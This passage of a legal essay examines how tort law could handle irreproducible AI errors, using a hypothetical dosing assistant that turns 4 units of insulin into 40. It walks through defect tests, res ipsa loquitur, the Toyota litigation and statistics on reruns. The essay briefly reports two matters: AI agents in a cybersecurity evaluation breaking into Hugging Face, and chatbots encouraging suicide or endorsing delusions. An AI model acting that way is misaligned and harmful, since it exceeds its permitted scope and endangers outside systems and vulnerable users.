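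Geistfeld's reading of the Restatement would give developers a reason to leave out safety instructions. Suppose one developer tells its dosing assistant never to write an unsafe dose, and a competitor gives its assistant no such instruction. The instruction prevents most unsafe doses but not all. Under this reading, the first developer is strictly liable for each unsafe dose that gets through, while the competitor can defend its more dangerous product under the reasonableness test in section 2(b).

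How often this would happen depends on how developers write their safety measures. An instruction never to write an unsafe dose states an outcome, but a developer can also add an ordinary program that blocks any insulin order more than three times the patient's previous dose. That program has a definite trigger, like the airbag. If the last dose was 4 units and the program allows an order for 40, it has violated its specification, and it is hard to see why the developer should escape strict liability. If the order goes from 4 units to 10 and injures the patient, the program has worked as intended, and the question becomes whether three times was a sensible limit. The perfection tax is a real concern for instructions to a model, but much less of one for safeguards with fixed rules.

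Geistfeld proposes returning to section 402A of the Restatement (Second), the older rule from which modern strict liability grew. He reads it as a kind of warranty that the product will meet consumers' expectations of safety. Under this test, a safety measure is defective if it performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, and adequately warned consumers do not expect every risk to disappear.

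The insulin patient's difficulty is that only the hospital received the warning. Herbosch notes that in medical cases a manufacturer may only need to warn the physician. Ramakrishnan makes a related criticism of tests based on consumer expectations, which can ignore people who never chose the product. He cites a federal appeal decision on fertiliser that someone had turned into a weapon. The court dismissed an injured person's claim because nobody could show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

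The content of the warning would also matter. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives a hospital almost no useful information, and a court that accepted it as adequate would let developers avoid liability just by including that sentence. A notice that the assistant gets about one order in 2,000 wrong is more useful because the hospital can plan around that figure. If the true rate turns out to be one in 200, the patient can also use the notice to show that the product was more dangerous than the developer had led the hospital to expect.

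### Infected blood and suspect pacemakers

Courts in Europe and Britain do not have to classify a defect as one of manufacturing or design, because they ask only whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. Judges must still decide whether to assess the individual item or the group it came from. In two well-known cases, the courts disagreed on this question but both found for the claimants' side.

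The English High Court decided *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Another* in March 2001. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions of infected blood. The blood authorities knew that some donated blood carried the virus but could not tell which bags were infected. According to the All England Law Reports (2001), the parties disputed whether an infected bag was a "standard" product, which performs as its producer intended, or a "non-standard" one, which has a harmful characteristic that the standard product lacks. The authorities argued that all blood was a standard product with an inherent risk, and that the public could expect them to take every reasonable precaution but not to supply perfectly clean blood.

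Mr Justice Burton disagreed and treated the infected bags as non-standard. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains that he did not accept the unavoidability of the risk as a relevant circumstance. He also rejected the "development risks" defence, which protects producers from defects that science could not have discovered at the time. The defence failed because the authorities knew that blood might be infected, even though they could not detect the virus in a particular bag.

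The blood case closely resembles a stochastic failure. The developer of the dosing assistant knows that some orders will be wrong but cannot predict which. If each order is like a bag of blood, the order for 40 is a non-standard product, and the developer is liable even if no precaution could have prevented it. The developer is in a worse position than the blood authorities in one respect, because they had no test for the virus, while a developer can check every dose before it reaches the chart.

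Later English judges have been more sympathetic to producers. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), about a fractured hip implant, the High Court found the division into standard and non-standard products unhelpful and held that the ease of avoiding a risk could be relevant after all. A patient suing a developer in England today would rely on the blood case, and the developer would cite *Wilkes* in response.

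The second decision concerned pacemakers and implantable defibrillators made by Boston Scientific. Lincoln Daily News' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* reported that in 2005 the company that imported the pacemakers into Germany told doctors that a component sealing the device might gradually degrade and drain the battery early. The importer recommended that doctors consider replacing the pacemakers and supplied new ones free, but it disputed the bills for the surgery. Nobody could show whether the old pacemakers had been faulty because, according to Courthouse News, they had been destroyed without being tested.

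The EU Court of Justice ruled on 5 March 2015 that where products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that any particular one is. The Court reasoned that patients who depend on the medical devices at issue are entitled to a "particularly high" level of safety, as quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft. It found the lack of safety in the products' "abnormal potential for damage", a passage that Sanchez-Graells singles out as very significant in *Don't skip a beat*. EU Law Radar reports that the Court also allowed patients' insurers to recover the cost of replacement surgery.

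This precedent is more useful to a patient who cannot reproduce a failure. A model version is a production series of identical units. If hospital records show that version 3.1 of the assistant writes ten times as many wrong doses as version 3.0, a court could classify every copy of 3.1 as defective, and the patient would not need to make the assistant write 40 again.

The Court tied its ruling to products like the implants in the case. A dosing tool for hospital patients is arguably similar, since they too depend on it and cannot protect themselves, but an office chatbot is not. A court would also need to know what failure rate is normal before it could call a product's rate abnormal. The claims in that case were for the cost of removing a suspect device, which followed directly from the suspicion. The insulin patient is claiming for an injury and still has to prove that the assistant, and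 not a person or another program, wrote the 40.

### How much failure to tolerate

If the model version is the unit, every AI system will have some failure rate, and a court has to decide what rate is too high. Several scholars, including Geistfeld in 2017 and Gerhard Wagner in 2019, have proposed judging an AI system by its average performance rather than by the individual failure that caused the injury. A system would be defective if it made more errors overall than a benchmark such as a competent human or a comparable system.

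This approach is attractive when a failure is irreproducible, because an average can be measured without repeating any particular error. An expert could take 100,000 past orders and compare the dose each doctor gave with the dose the assistant wrote. If the true error rate is 1 in 2,000, the expert would expect to find about 50 errors, though the count would usually vary between 36 and 64 by chance. Ramakrishnan points out that courts already look at a product line's overall fatality rate in car cases, and that they can do the same for AI without explaining what happens inside the model.

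However, average performance is too lenient to be the only test of defect. Suppose that hospital staff who copy orders by hand make such an error once in every 1,000 orders. The assistant, at 1 in 2,000, would pass, even if the developer had left out a cheap safeguard that would have made its errors twenty times rarer. An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. If the assistant makes all its errors on the 2 per cent of orders that doctors write by hand, its error rate on those orders is 1 in 40.

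The blood case shows that a court may look beyond averages, because the authorities were liable to people who had received infected bags even though most bags were clean. A low failure rate may still be good evidence that a design is reasonable, but comparing the system with humans does not show whether the developer should have done more. To decide that, a court has to look at particular precautions and what they cost.

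### Pricing a dose check

The risk-utility test makes that comparison. Suppose the assistant writes a wrong dose in 1 of every 2,000 orders. The developer could have added a dose-range check, a program that compares each dose with the patient's weight, diagnosis and previous doses and holds unusual ones for a pharmacist to review. With the check, a wrong dose reaches the chart in 1 of every 20,000 orders. Nurses catch most of the wrong doses that reach the chart, so 1 in 50 causes harm, at an average cost of $100,000. For a hospital with 200,000 orders a year, the figures are as follows.

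| Per 200,000 orders | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses in the chart | 100 | 10 |
| Errors that cause harm | 2 | 0.2 |
| Expected cost of harm | $200,000 | $20,000 |

The check prevents $180,000 of expected harm, or $0.90 per order. The same result comes from a single line of arithmetic:

value of the check per order = (1/2,000 − 1/20,000) × 1/50 × $100,000 = $0.90

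A developer that leaves out the check has sold a product with a design defect if the check costs less than $0.90 per order, but the omission is reasonable if it costs more. Strictly, as Herbosch notes, the claimant must show both that a safer alternative existed and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. But a developer would find it difficult to argue that a dosing tool was reasonably safe when it lacked a safeguard that cost less than the injuries it would have prevented.

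The cost of the check includes the cost of its false alarms. Suppose running the software costs $0.10 per order and the check wrongly stops 2 per cent of correct orders. If each false alarm takes a pharmacist five minutes at $60 an hour, false alarms add another $0.10 per order, and the total of $0.20 is well below the check's value of $0.90. If the check stops 20 per cent of correct orders, false alarms cost about $1.00 per order, and the check costs more than it is worth. Too many warnings also make people careless about the real ones, which Herbosch discusses as alert fatigue. If pharmacists approve half of the wrong doses that the check flags, its value falls to $0.45.

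Lawyers will dispute the inputs. If 1 error in 10 causes harm instead of 1 in 50, the check is worth $4.50 per order. But experts can estimate these rates and prices from records of many orders, without making the assistant write 40 again. To link the missing check to the accident, an expert can run the check on the 40-unit order, along with the patient's weight and previous doses. It needs the patient data because 40 units of insulin is a normal dose for some patients, so a single limit for all orders might have let the order through.

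The patient could propose other alternatives besides the dose check. If the 40 came from an unlucky random draw, the developer could have prevented it with a top-p setting that excludes very unlikely tokens, which would cost the developer almost nothing. Herbosch writes that the alternative may be a product without AI, if it keeps the advantages that made the AI product worth using. A form with a box for the dose, which ordinary software copies into the chart, would never turn a 4 into a 40. The developer would reply that hospitals bought the assistant because it can read orders that doctors dictate or write in their own words. That reply is not very convincing if most of a hospital's orders already arrive as typed numbers.

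States differ on who must produce these figures. California's risk-benefit instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, favors claimants more than the Restatement does. Once the patient proves that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. This rule gives someone suing over an AI system a large advantage, because the developer is likely to hold most of the error rates and cost estimates.

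Ramakrishnan nevertheless doubts that design is the right question for many AI failures. Often the real complaint is that the developer tested too little and released a model with a dangerous tendency that it should have found. He argues that asking a jury about "an alternative design" in such a case is confusing or at best indirect, and that a negligence claim raises the question more plainly. In the insulin case, a missing dose check is a fault in the product, while a failure to run 50,000 test orders before release is a fault in the developer's conduct. The patient can plead both, though a negligence claim may not survive if it merely repeats the design claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors*, a California appeal court held that a jury could not find that a car was negligently designed but that its design was not defective.

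The calculation can also work against a patient. Once the check is in place, the remaining errors cause only $0.10 of expected harm per order, so the developer may reasonably leave out a further improvement that costs $0.50 per order, even if it would remove every error. A patient whose 40 the check misses would have no design claim under section 2(b). If the court had treated the output as the unit, the same patient could recover under section 2(a) without any argument about what precautions cost.

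## Inferring fault or defect from the accident itself

The insulin patient may never learn why the dosing assistant wrote 40, or what its developer should have done differently. Courts have long let some claimants win even when an accident is unexplained. In negligence cases, res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a court infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened. In product liability cases, the malfunction doctrine similarly lets a court infer a defect without identifying it. Both rules require a judgment about what usually causes a given kind of accident, and few judges or jurors know what usually causes a language model to give a wrong dose.

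### The barrel and the bottle

Res ipsa loquitur began with *Byrne v Boadle*, an English case of 1863. A barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and hit a man in the street. He had no evidence of how it had come loose, and the owner argued that he therefore had no case. As Casey (2019) recounts in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Chief Baron Pollock answered that sometimes "the mere fact of the accident having occurred is evidence of negligence". Barrels rarely fall out of warehouses where people handle them carefully, and only the people inside could have let this one fall.

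Later courts turned this reasoning into a test. The older form of the test requires the claimant to show that the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, that the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused it, and that the claimant did not cause it.

Exclusive control soon became a problem for people injured by manufactured goods. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a waitress was putting bottles into a restaurant's refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. The bottler had given up control of it at least 36 hours earlier, and a colleague had thrown the pieces away, so no expert could examine them. California's Supreme Court still allowed the inference. It was enough that the bottler had control when the carelessness probably occurred, provided the evidence showed nobody had damaged the bottle since. Justice Traynor agreed with the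 result but thought the court should hold the bottler liable without a finding of negligence, a view that later helped create modern strict liability.

William Prosser, the leading American tort scholar of the period, called the exclusive control requirement "misleading and pernicious". In his example, which Casey repeats, a driver is in control of a car when its axle suddenly breaks, but the natural suspect is whoever supplied the car. The Restatement (Second) of Torts accordingly requires that the evidence sufficiently eliminate other responsible causes. The Restatement (Third) drops control altogether. Under its test, which Ramakrishnan quotes, a court may infer negligence if such accidents are usually caused by the carelessness of a "class of actors" that includes the defendant.

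In most American states, a claimant who meets the test gets only an inference, though a few states grant a presumption.

### Developer, hospital and clinician

No single party controls the dosing assistant. The developer trained the model and may run it on its own servers. The hospital wrote some of its instructions and chose which parts of the chart it would read, and a doctor typed or dictated the order. Under the older test, each of them can argue that the other two also had control.

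*Escola* lets the patient get around this problem if nobody has altered the assistant since it left the developer, which the hospital's settings and change records could show. But if the hospital rewrote the instructions a week before the accident, that change may have caused the error, just as a bottle may explode because somebody dropped it after delivery. The patient has a stronger case if the developer hosts the assistant, because the developer then controlled the model when it produced the 40, much as the warehouse staff controlled the barrel.

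The patient could also try to use the inference against all the defendants at once. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and California's Supreme Court let him use the inference against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him. He had been unconscious and could not know who had hurt him. The insulin patient knows just as little about what happened inside the hospital's computers. But the defendants in *Ybarra* had all taken part in the patient's care, unlike a software company, and other courts have been wary of extending the case.

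Under the newer test, the relevant class of actors depends heavily on how the court describes the accident. If it is described as a tenfold insulin overdose in a hospital, a type of accident that staff usually cause, the class is hospitals and clinicians. If it is described as an overdose that happened because a medication program turned a 4 into a 40, the class is the people who built or configured the program. The patient can use the narrower description only with evidence that the program wrote the 40, such as a log entry. Without that evidence, the patient has proved at most that somebody was careless, and Prosser observed that this is never enough.

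Ramakrishnan prefers the newer test for AI, because asking who had control does little to separate cases that suggest a careless developer from those that do not. Even so, a log showing that the assistant wrote the 40 doesn't settle whether such errors "ordinarily" result from negligence, because every language model makes mistakes, including those built by careful people.

### Inferring a defect without naming it

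Under the malfunction doctrine, a court may infer a defect if product defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident, and if this one did not result solely from something other than a defect present at the time of sale. The doctrine is usually stated as it appears in section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which a federal court quoted in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing* (2013).

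In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a driver feels something crack below the steering column of a car with 300 miles on it, and the car turns into a wall. Her expert identifies four manufacturing and design defects that could have caused the accident but cannot say which one did. The driver may still rely on the inference of a defect. A patient using section 3 could therefore avoid choosing between a manufacturing and a design defect.

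The patient's expert could draw up a similar list for the dosing assistant: mislabelled training data, an excessive temperature setting, a near-tie that rounding tipped the wrong way, and an unlucky draw from a well-built model. In the driver's case, it did not matter which candidate was to blame, because all four were defects. But an unlucky draw from a system whose developer took every reasonable precaution may not be a defect under the design test, so the expert would have to show that the first three explanations together are more likely than the fourth.

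The word "solely" makes the second condition of section 3 easier for the patient to meet. If a doctor scrawled "4U" and the assistant read it as 40, the handwriting contributed to the error, but a dosing tool that cannot handle doctors' handwriting may also be defective. A change the hospital made after delivery is a bigger obstacle if it fully explains the error. When the developer updates a hosted model, the patient can argue that the time of sale is the date the new version replaced the old one.

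Ramakrishnan reports that many states accept this kind of malfunction doctrine. The doctrine allows only an inference of defect, while new EU law creates a similar presumption for obvious malfunctions.

### What a single error proves

How strongly one error points to carelessness is a question of probability. Suppose that 10 per cent of developers are careless, that careless developers' systems write a wrong dose once in every 2,000 orders, and that careful developers' systems do so once in every 20,000. Take 100 developers whose systems each handle 20,000 orders. The 10 careless developers' systems make 10 errors each, or 100 in total, and the 90 careful developers' systems make one each, or 90 in total. Of the 190 errors, 100 come from careless developers, which is 53 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

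probability of carelessness, given one error = (0.10 × 1/2,000) ÷ (0.10 × 1/2,000 + 0.90 × 1/20,000) = 53%

On these figures the patient would narrowly prove carelessness. If careful systems instead err once in 10,000 orders, they make 180 of the errors, the probability of carelessness falls to 36 per cent, and the patient fails to prove it. The strength of the inference therefore depends on how often a system still fails after every reasonable precaution (the residual failure rate).

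| Error rate of careful systems | Errors from careless developers | Errors from careful developers | Chance that the developer was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 18 | 85% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

In the last row, careful and careless systems fail equally often, so an error leaves the probability of carelessness unchanged at 10 per cent. If one developer in ten is careless, careless systems must fail more than nine times as often as careful ones before a single error makes carelessness more likely than not.

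The older wording of res ipsa loquitur can lead a court to infer negligence too readily. Under that wording, a court asks whether such an accident ordinarily happens without negligence, and the answer seems to be no if a careful system errs only once in 10,000 orders. But careless systems also err rarely, and there are far fewer of them, so careful systems may still cause most of these accidents. Under the newer wording, a court asks what such accidents ordinarily result from, which is closer to the right calculation. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises a related doubt about whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

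The starting figure, which matters as much as the error rates, should be the share of orders that careless developers handle, not their share of firms. If careless developers make up 10 per cent of firms but handle only 5 per cent of orders, the 53 per cent drops to 34 per cent.

The 1,000 correct reruns are not a fair sample of the assistant's work, because they repeat one order and the error rates above are averages over many orders. If they were a fair sample, they would reduce the probability of carelessness from 53 to 41 per cent, because a careless system is more likely than a careful one to make at least one error in that many runs. Searching the hospital's other records would be more useful than rerunning the same order. If the next 2,000 orders contained exactly one more wrong dose, the probability would rise from 53 to 82 per cent.

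No court requires a calculation like this, and the 10 per cent is invented. Jurors unconsciously supply such figures from experience when the case involves a falling barrel, but they have no such experience with dosing software. An expert must therefore supply the figures, and the developer holds most of the data. Even a result above one half would establish only that the developer was careless. It would not establish that the carelessness produced this particular 40, because carefully developed systems occasionally write one too.

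### Toyota's unintended acceleration

The fullest American test of these rules on software was the litigation by Toyota drivers who said their cars had sped up on their own. Toyota's recalls in 2009 and 2010 set off many lawsuits, and the company paid about $1.6 billion to settle claims over the cars' lost value (Claims Journal, 2013). Drivers who had crashed faced the same difficulty as the insulin patient. The cars generally behaved normally afterwards, and Toyota could reply that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal.

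The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause. An appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* arranges possible hardware and software failures in a fishbone diagram, a branching chart of causes, so that the engineers could examine each one. In February 2011 NHTSA announced that they had found no electronic flaw capable of producing the large throttle openings behind dangerous high-speed incidents. The known defects, sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped them, were mechanical. However, the engineers warned that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a complex system free of errors, so an electronic fault could not be ruled out.

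In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury found against Toyota in *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The claimants' software expert, Michael Barr, testified that a single flipped bit could stop one of the tasks on the car's computer and leave the throttle open, and that engineers had produced this effect in test cars by deliberately stopping the task. Nobody could show that a bit had flipped in Bookout's car, but the jury awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

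In the same month, a federal judge reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In April 2009, Ida St. John, who was 83, had stopped her 2005 Camry at a junction outside a school in Georgia. She testified that the car accelerated as soon as she took her foot off the brake, although she had not touched the accelerator, and that braking did nothing. The car crossed the school yard and hit a brick column by the gymnasium. Her estate had many experts, but none could identify a software fault that had caused the crash, so Toyota asked the judge to end the case.

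Selna refused and sent the design defect and warning claims to trial. He relied heavily on the fact that the Camry's software did not record its own failures. If it had, he reasoned, the absence of any recorded fault would have supported Toyota. Since it had not, the absence of evidence was "merely inconclusive". He compared the case with an earlier one about a tyre whose blowout had destroyed the defective part, in which a Georgia court had refused to protect manufacturers whose defects destroy the evidence. (He dismissed the manufacturing and negligence claims for unrelated reasons: the estate was no longer pursuing the first, and Georgia does not recognise a separate claim for negligent design.)

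Toyota's best argument was that Georgia courts had rejected the malfunction doctrine. They had thrown out claims over a truck's failed brakes and over airbags that did not open, because the claimants had not ruled out causes such as poor repairs. Selna distinguished those cases because the parties agreed that something had malfunctioned and disputed only the cause. In St. John's case, the parties disputed whether the car had malfunctioned at all. If the jury believed that she had not pressed the accelerator, that would rule out the only competing explanation.

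The insulin patient can use part of this argument. A jury could believe the doctor and nurses who testify that nobody typed 40, just as it could have believed St. John. But their testimony would not rule out the hospital's other software, so the patient still needs evidence about which program wrote the number.

Selna still expected the estate's experts to do the tests they could do. He excluded one expert's opinion blaming a specific bug, because the expert admitted that engineers could test for the bug but had not tested for it. He also barred Barr from telling the jury about the task at the centre of his theory, because stopping that task would freeze the throttle where it was, and St. John's car had accelerated from a standstill. An expert who blames the temperature setting for the 40 should therefore expect to have to run the assistant at that setting, and the explanation must fit what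 happened.

The estate also had evidence that did not depend on finding the fault. Its experts described alternative designs, including a system that would cut the throttle when the driver braked, and Toyota had received repeated complaints of surging Camrys in the years after it introduced electronic throttles. According to Claims Journal, St. John's case was to be the first of the consolidated federal injury and death cases tried. Toyota opened settlement talks covering hundreds of such claims that December, so the case never reached a jury. The ruling therefore shows only that a claim without an identified fault can get to trial, and it is one federal judge's prediction of how Georgia's highest court would decide.

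### A surgical robot and no expert

Roland Mracek's lawsuit was less successful, although the robot in his case had clearly malfunctioned. In 2005, surgeons at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania began to remove his prostate with a da Vinci surgical robot. The robot displayed error messages, the team could not get it working, and the surgeon finished the operation with other equipment. Mracek later suffered bleeding, pain and erectile dysfunction, and he sued the robot's maker.

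Mracek offered no expert report and argued that the surgical robot's malfunction was obvious enough for a jury to infer a defect. Pennsylvania law allowed that inference only if he also ruled out other reasonable explanations. The federal district court ruled against him in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), and an appeals court agreed in 2010. No evidence connected the robot's failure to his injuries, which can also result from prostate surgery that goes as planned, and jurors could not work out the connection on their own.

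The insulin patient would find the medical part easier to prove, since a large overdose of insulin has well-known effects. The technical part is harder, because Mracek's robot signaled that something was wrong, while the assistant wrote 40 with no more warning than when it writes 4. St. John's estate reached trial without identifying a fault, but it had a team of experts. A patient who relies on the error alone, with no expert to explain what usually causes it, is closer to Mracek's position.

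### Casey's case for inference

Casey, then a lecturer at Stanford Law School, argues that courts can already handle robot accidents under existing law. Many scholars have proposed new liability rules for robots because nobody can find the fault among millions of lines of code. Casey replies that a court can infer fault without reading the code, just as Chief Baron Pollock inferred it without seeing inside the warehouse. Courts have long applied the same reasoning to machines, and in 1968 a California appeal court applied res ipsa loquitur to an airliner's autopilot.

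Casey's main evidence is a set of California accident reports. Between 2014 and September 2018, self-driving cars in the state had at least 120 accidents, 86 of them while the car was driving itself. Investigators had no access to the software, but according to Casey they assigned fault every time. They used the cars' cameras, radar and other sensors to reconstruct what had happened. If the record showed that a human had driven carelessly, they blamed the human, and otherwise they presumed the car was at fault. Casey found no report that any of these accidents had led to a trial.

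Casey values res ipsa loquitur for accidents that remain unexplained because, once the inference applies, the manufacturer has a strong reason to disclose any evidence that would clear it. If it has no such evidence, it bears the loss, which it can afford.

The California record supports Casey less than it seems to. The self-driving car was at fault in only 2 of the 86 accidents, and many of the rest were simple cases, such as a human driver hitting the back of a stationary car, so investigators rarely had to infer anything about the software. He also acknowledges that none of these decisions formally applied res ipsa loquitur. Traffic rules define careless driving by what the car visibly does, so a video of a car running a red light is strong evidence of fault. A log showing that the assistant wrote 40 proves that it made an error, but not that its developer was careless, because even a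 careful developer's assistant sometimes makes that error.

Casey's approach also depends on having the right record. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night. After watching the dashcam video, the local police chief said Herzberg had come out of the shadows and that no human driver could have reacted in time. But the car also had laser and radar sensors, which work in the dark and should have detected her. In the insulin case, the doctor's order alone would be an incomplete record too, because the assistant may also have read an old 40-unit dose in the chart.

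### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a malfunction doctrine within negligence law. A claimant who shows that an AI model clearly malfunctioned could take the question of carelessness to the jury without further evidence, expert or otherwise. The claimant would still have to prove causation. He also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

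He offers two ways to decide what counts as a malfunction. The first covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, such as encouraging a user to kill himself. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by the user or third parties. A dosing assistant that multiplies an insulin dose by ten falls within the second. It would not matter that the hospital, not the patient, chose the product, because third parties' expectations count.

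The proposal would help most with the cost of experts. According to Ramakrishnan, much of the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies, and many outside specialists used to work for them and may still own shares in them or depend on them for access to models. Mracek lost for lack of an expert, and a patient suing an AI developer may struggle to hire one at any price.

Critics could object that such a rule would remove a useful incentive to investigate, since claimants who have to prove carelessness dig up internal documents that can prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan thinks it unfair to make an injured person with a good claim bear that burden for everyone else's benefit. He adds that claimants investigate anyway, because evidence of bad conduct increases damages. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months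 of planned safety evaluation into one week.

The weakest step is his claim that a clear malfunction is powerful evidence of negligence. He reasons that the developer must have either missed a major risk that some precaution would have revealed, or known of the risk and released the model anyway. This is persuasive for a chatbot that repeatedly endorses a user's delusions, because a tendency that strong should show up in testing. It is much less persuasive for a model that gets one digit wrong in 20,000 orders, which can happen even if the developer overlooked nothing. That digit could cause a tenfold overdose, but the severity of an error doesn't determine how strongly it suggests carelessness.

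That does not make the rule bad, because the jury can still reject the inference. In a case like the patient's, the rule would mainly make the developer disclose its error rates, test results and reasons for leaving out a dose check. Only the developer has this information, so the rule seems a sensible starting point for the argument. The stronger version, which reverses the burden of proof, would be hard to justify for rare errors.

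### The objection from discretion

Courts may infer fault or defect from an accident, but they don't have to. Res ipsa loquitur has never had clear limits in English law, and Lord Shaw remarked in *Ballard v North British Railway* (1923) that nobody would have called it a principle if the phrase had not been in Latin. Judges decide case by case whether an accident is of a kind that supports the inference, so two patients with the same injury from the same software could get different rulings, and neither could predict the result before paying for a lawsuit.

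Judges are most likely to use their discretion for errors that look inexcusable, such as a tenfold overdose. They probably would not use it when a scan-reading system misses a faint tumour, because competent radiologists miss faint tumours too. Patients could therefore be left without a remedy even if the developer trained the system carelessly and it misses far more tumours than it should. Systems that perform worse for some groups, such as skin cancer detectors that are less accurate on dark skin, raise the same problem, because each missed diagnosis looks ordinary and the fault appears only in the statistics.

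German courts face a similar limit with *Anscheinsbeweis*, or prima facie proof, which lets a judge infer a cause from the typical course of events. A defendant can defeat the inference by showing a serious possibility that events took an unusual course. New AI systems have little history from which a court could judge what is typical.

Claimants can reduce this uncertainty by presenting error statistics. If they show that one model version makes ten times as many errors as its competitors, the judge has a reason to allow the inference regardless of how shocking the particular error was. But this helps only patients who can get the figures.

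### Foreseeable as a class

Negligence law generally requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, but not the exact way it happens. This weakens a developer's argument that nobody could have foreseen the error, even though the developer could not have known that the assistant would add a zero to this patient's order on this day, making it 40. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

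Stochastic failures fit this reasoning well. Even if the assistant gets only one order in a million wrong, the developer can expect about 100 wrong doses a year across 500 hospitals that each place 200,000 orders a year. No one can predict which orders will be wrong, but it is almost certain that some will be.

The class must still be narrow enough that the developer can tell what to guard against. A class defined as "AI systems make mistakes" would cover every failure and make all of them foreseeable. "The assistant will sometimes write ten times the ordered dose" is specific enough, and a dose check is an obvious response.

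California's suit against OpenAI relies on foreseeability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). If the court applies the ordinary rule, California will not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted which agents would attack or what steps they would take. It would be enough for foreseeability that agents given hacking tasks might attack a real outside system if the barriers around them were weak. OpenAI can dispute the allegations that the attack was foreseeable and that its safeguards were weak.

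Foreseeing a class of errors does not make a developer negligent if it has taken every reasonable precaution against them, but the developer can no longer use its system's randomness as an excuse. A company that can estimate how many wrong doses its product will write each year has the information to decide which safeguards are worth their cost, and a jury can ask how it used that information.

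## Proving causation when reruns give different results

In a design or negligence claim, the insulin patient has to show that the assistant wrote the 40 and that a safer assistant would probably have written 4. The medical link between the overdose and the injury is easier to prove. If a court treated the 40 itself as a manufacturing defect, the patient would only need to show that the assistant wrote it, because there would be no missing precaution to test. Reruns can help prove either point, but lawyers can easily read too much into them.

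### What clean reruns rule out

Suppose the assistant gets this order wrong with probability p each time it runs. The chance that n reruns are all correct is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an upper limit on the error rate, with 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 correct reruns, the limit is 3 errors per 1,000 runs, or 60 times a rate of 1 in 20,000.

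If the error's true rate is 1 in 20,000, an expert has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing it in 1,000 runs and needs about 60,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. At a tenth of a cent each, these runs would cost $60, so a developer that stopped at 1,000 should have to explain why. It may have stopped because more runs might produce evidence for the patient. Ramakrishnan warns more generally that the prospect of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

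The 3/n rule also holds only if each rerun is an independent trial under the original conditions. If the developer ran the order 1,000 times at temperature zero on an idle machine, it probably repeated one calculation 1,000 times, and the court should count that as a single run. A single correct run is compatible with an error rate as high as 95 per cent.

The limit matters because the patient's opponents will blame somebody else. Suppose hospital records suggest that staff mistype a dose by a factor of ten in one of every 50,000 orders. After 1,000 clean reruns, the assistant could still be up to 150 times as likely as the staff to make this error. The developer would need 150,000 clean reruns to bring the limit down to the staff's rate.

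A repeated failure is much stronger evidence than a clean record. If 60,000 reruns produce the answer 40 three times, the developer can no longer deny that the assistant makes this error, though the rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1 in 97,000 and 1 in 7,000.

### One order or every order

The assistant's error rate on this exact order can be very different from its average rate over all orders. The rate on this order helps show whether the assistant wrote this 40, while the average is more relevant to whether the product was defective or its developer careless.

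Two assistants with the same average error rate can fail in different ways. Suppose both get 1 order in 2,000 wrong. Assistant A has the same small chance of error on every order. Assistant B makes errors only on the 1 per cent of orders that it finds difficult, and it gets 1 in 20 of those wrong. If the assistant is A, 1,000 clean reruns of the patient's order are weak evidence, because they would happen about 61 per cent of the time. If it is B, they make it almost certain that the order, as rerun, is not a difficult one. In that case, either B received different text on the day of the accident or something else wrote the 40.

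An expert can find out which kind of assistant the hospital has by running 1,000 different orders 100 times each. Each assistant would make about 50 errors. A's errors would be scattered over about 49 orders, while B's would fall on about 10 orders, with about five on each.

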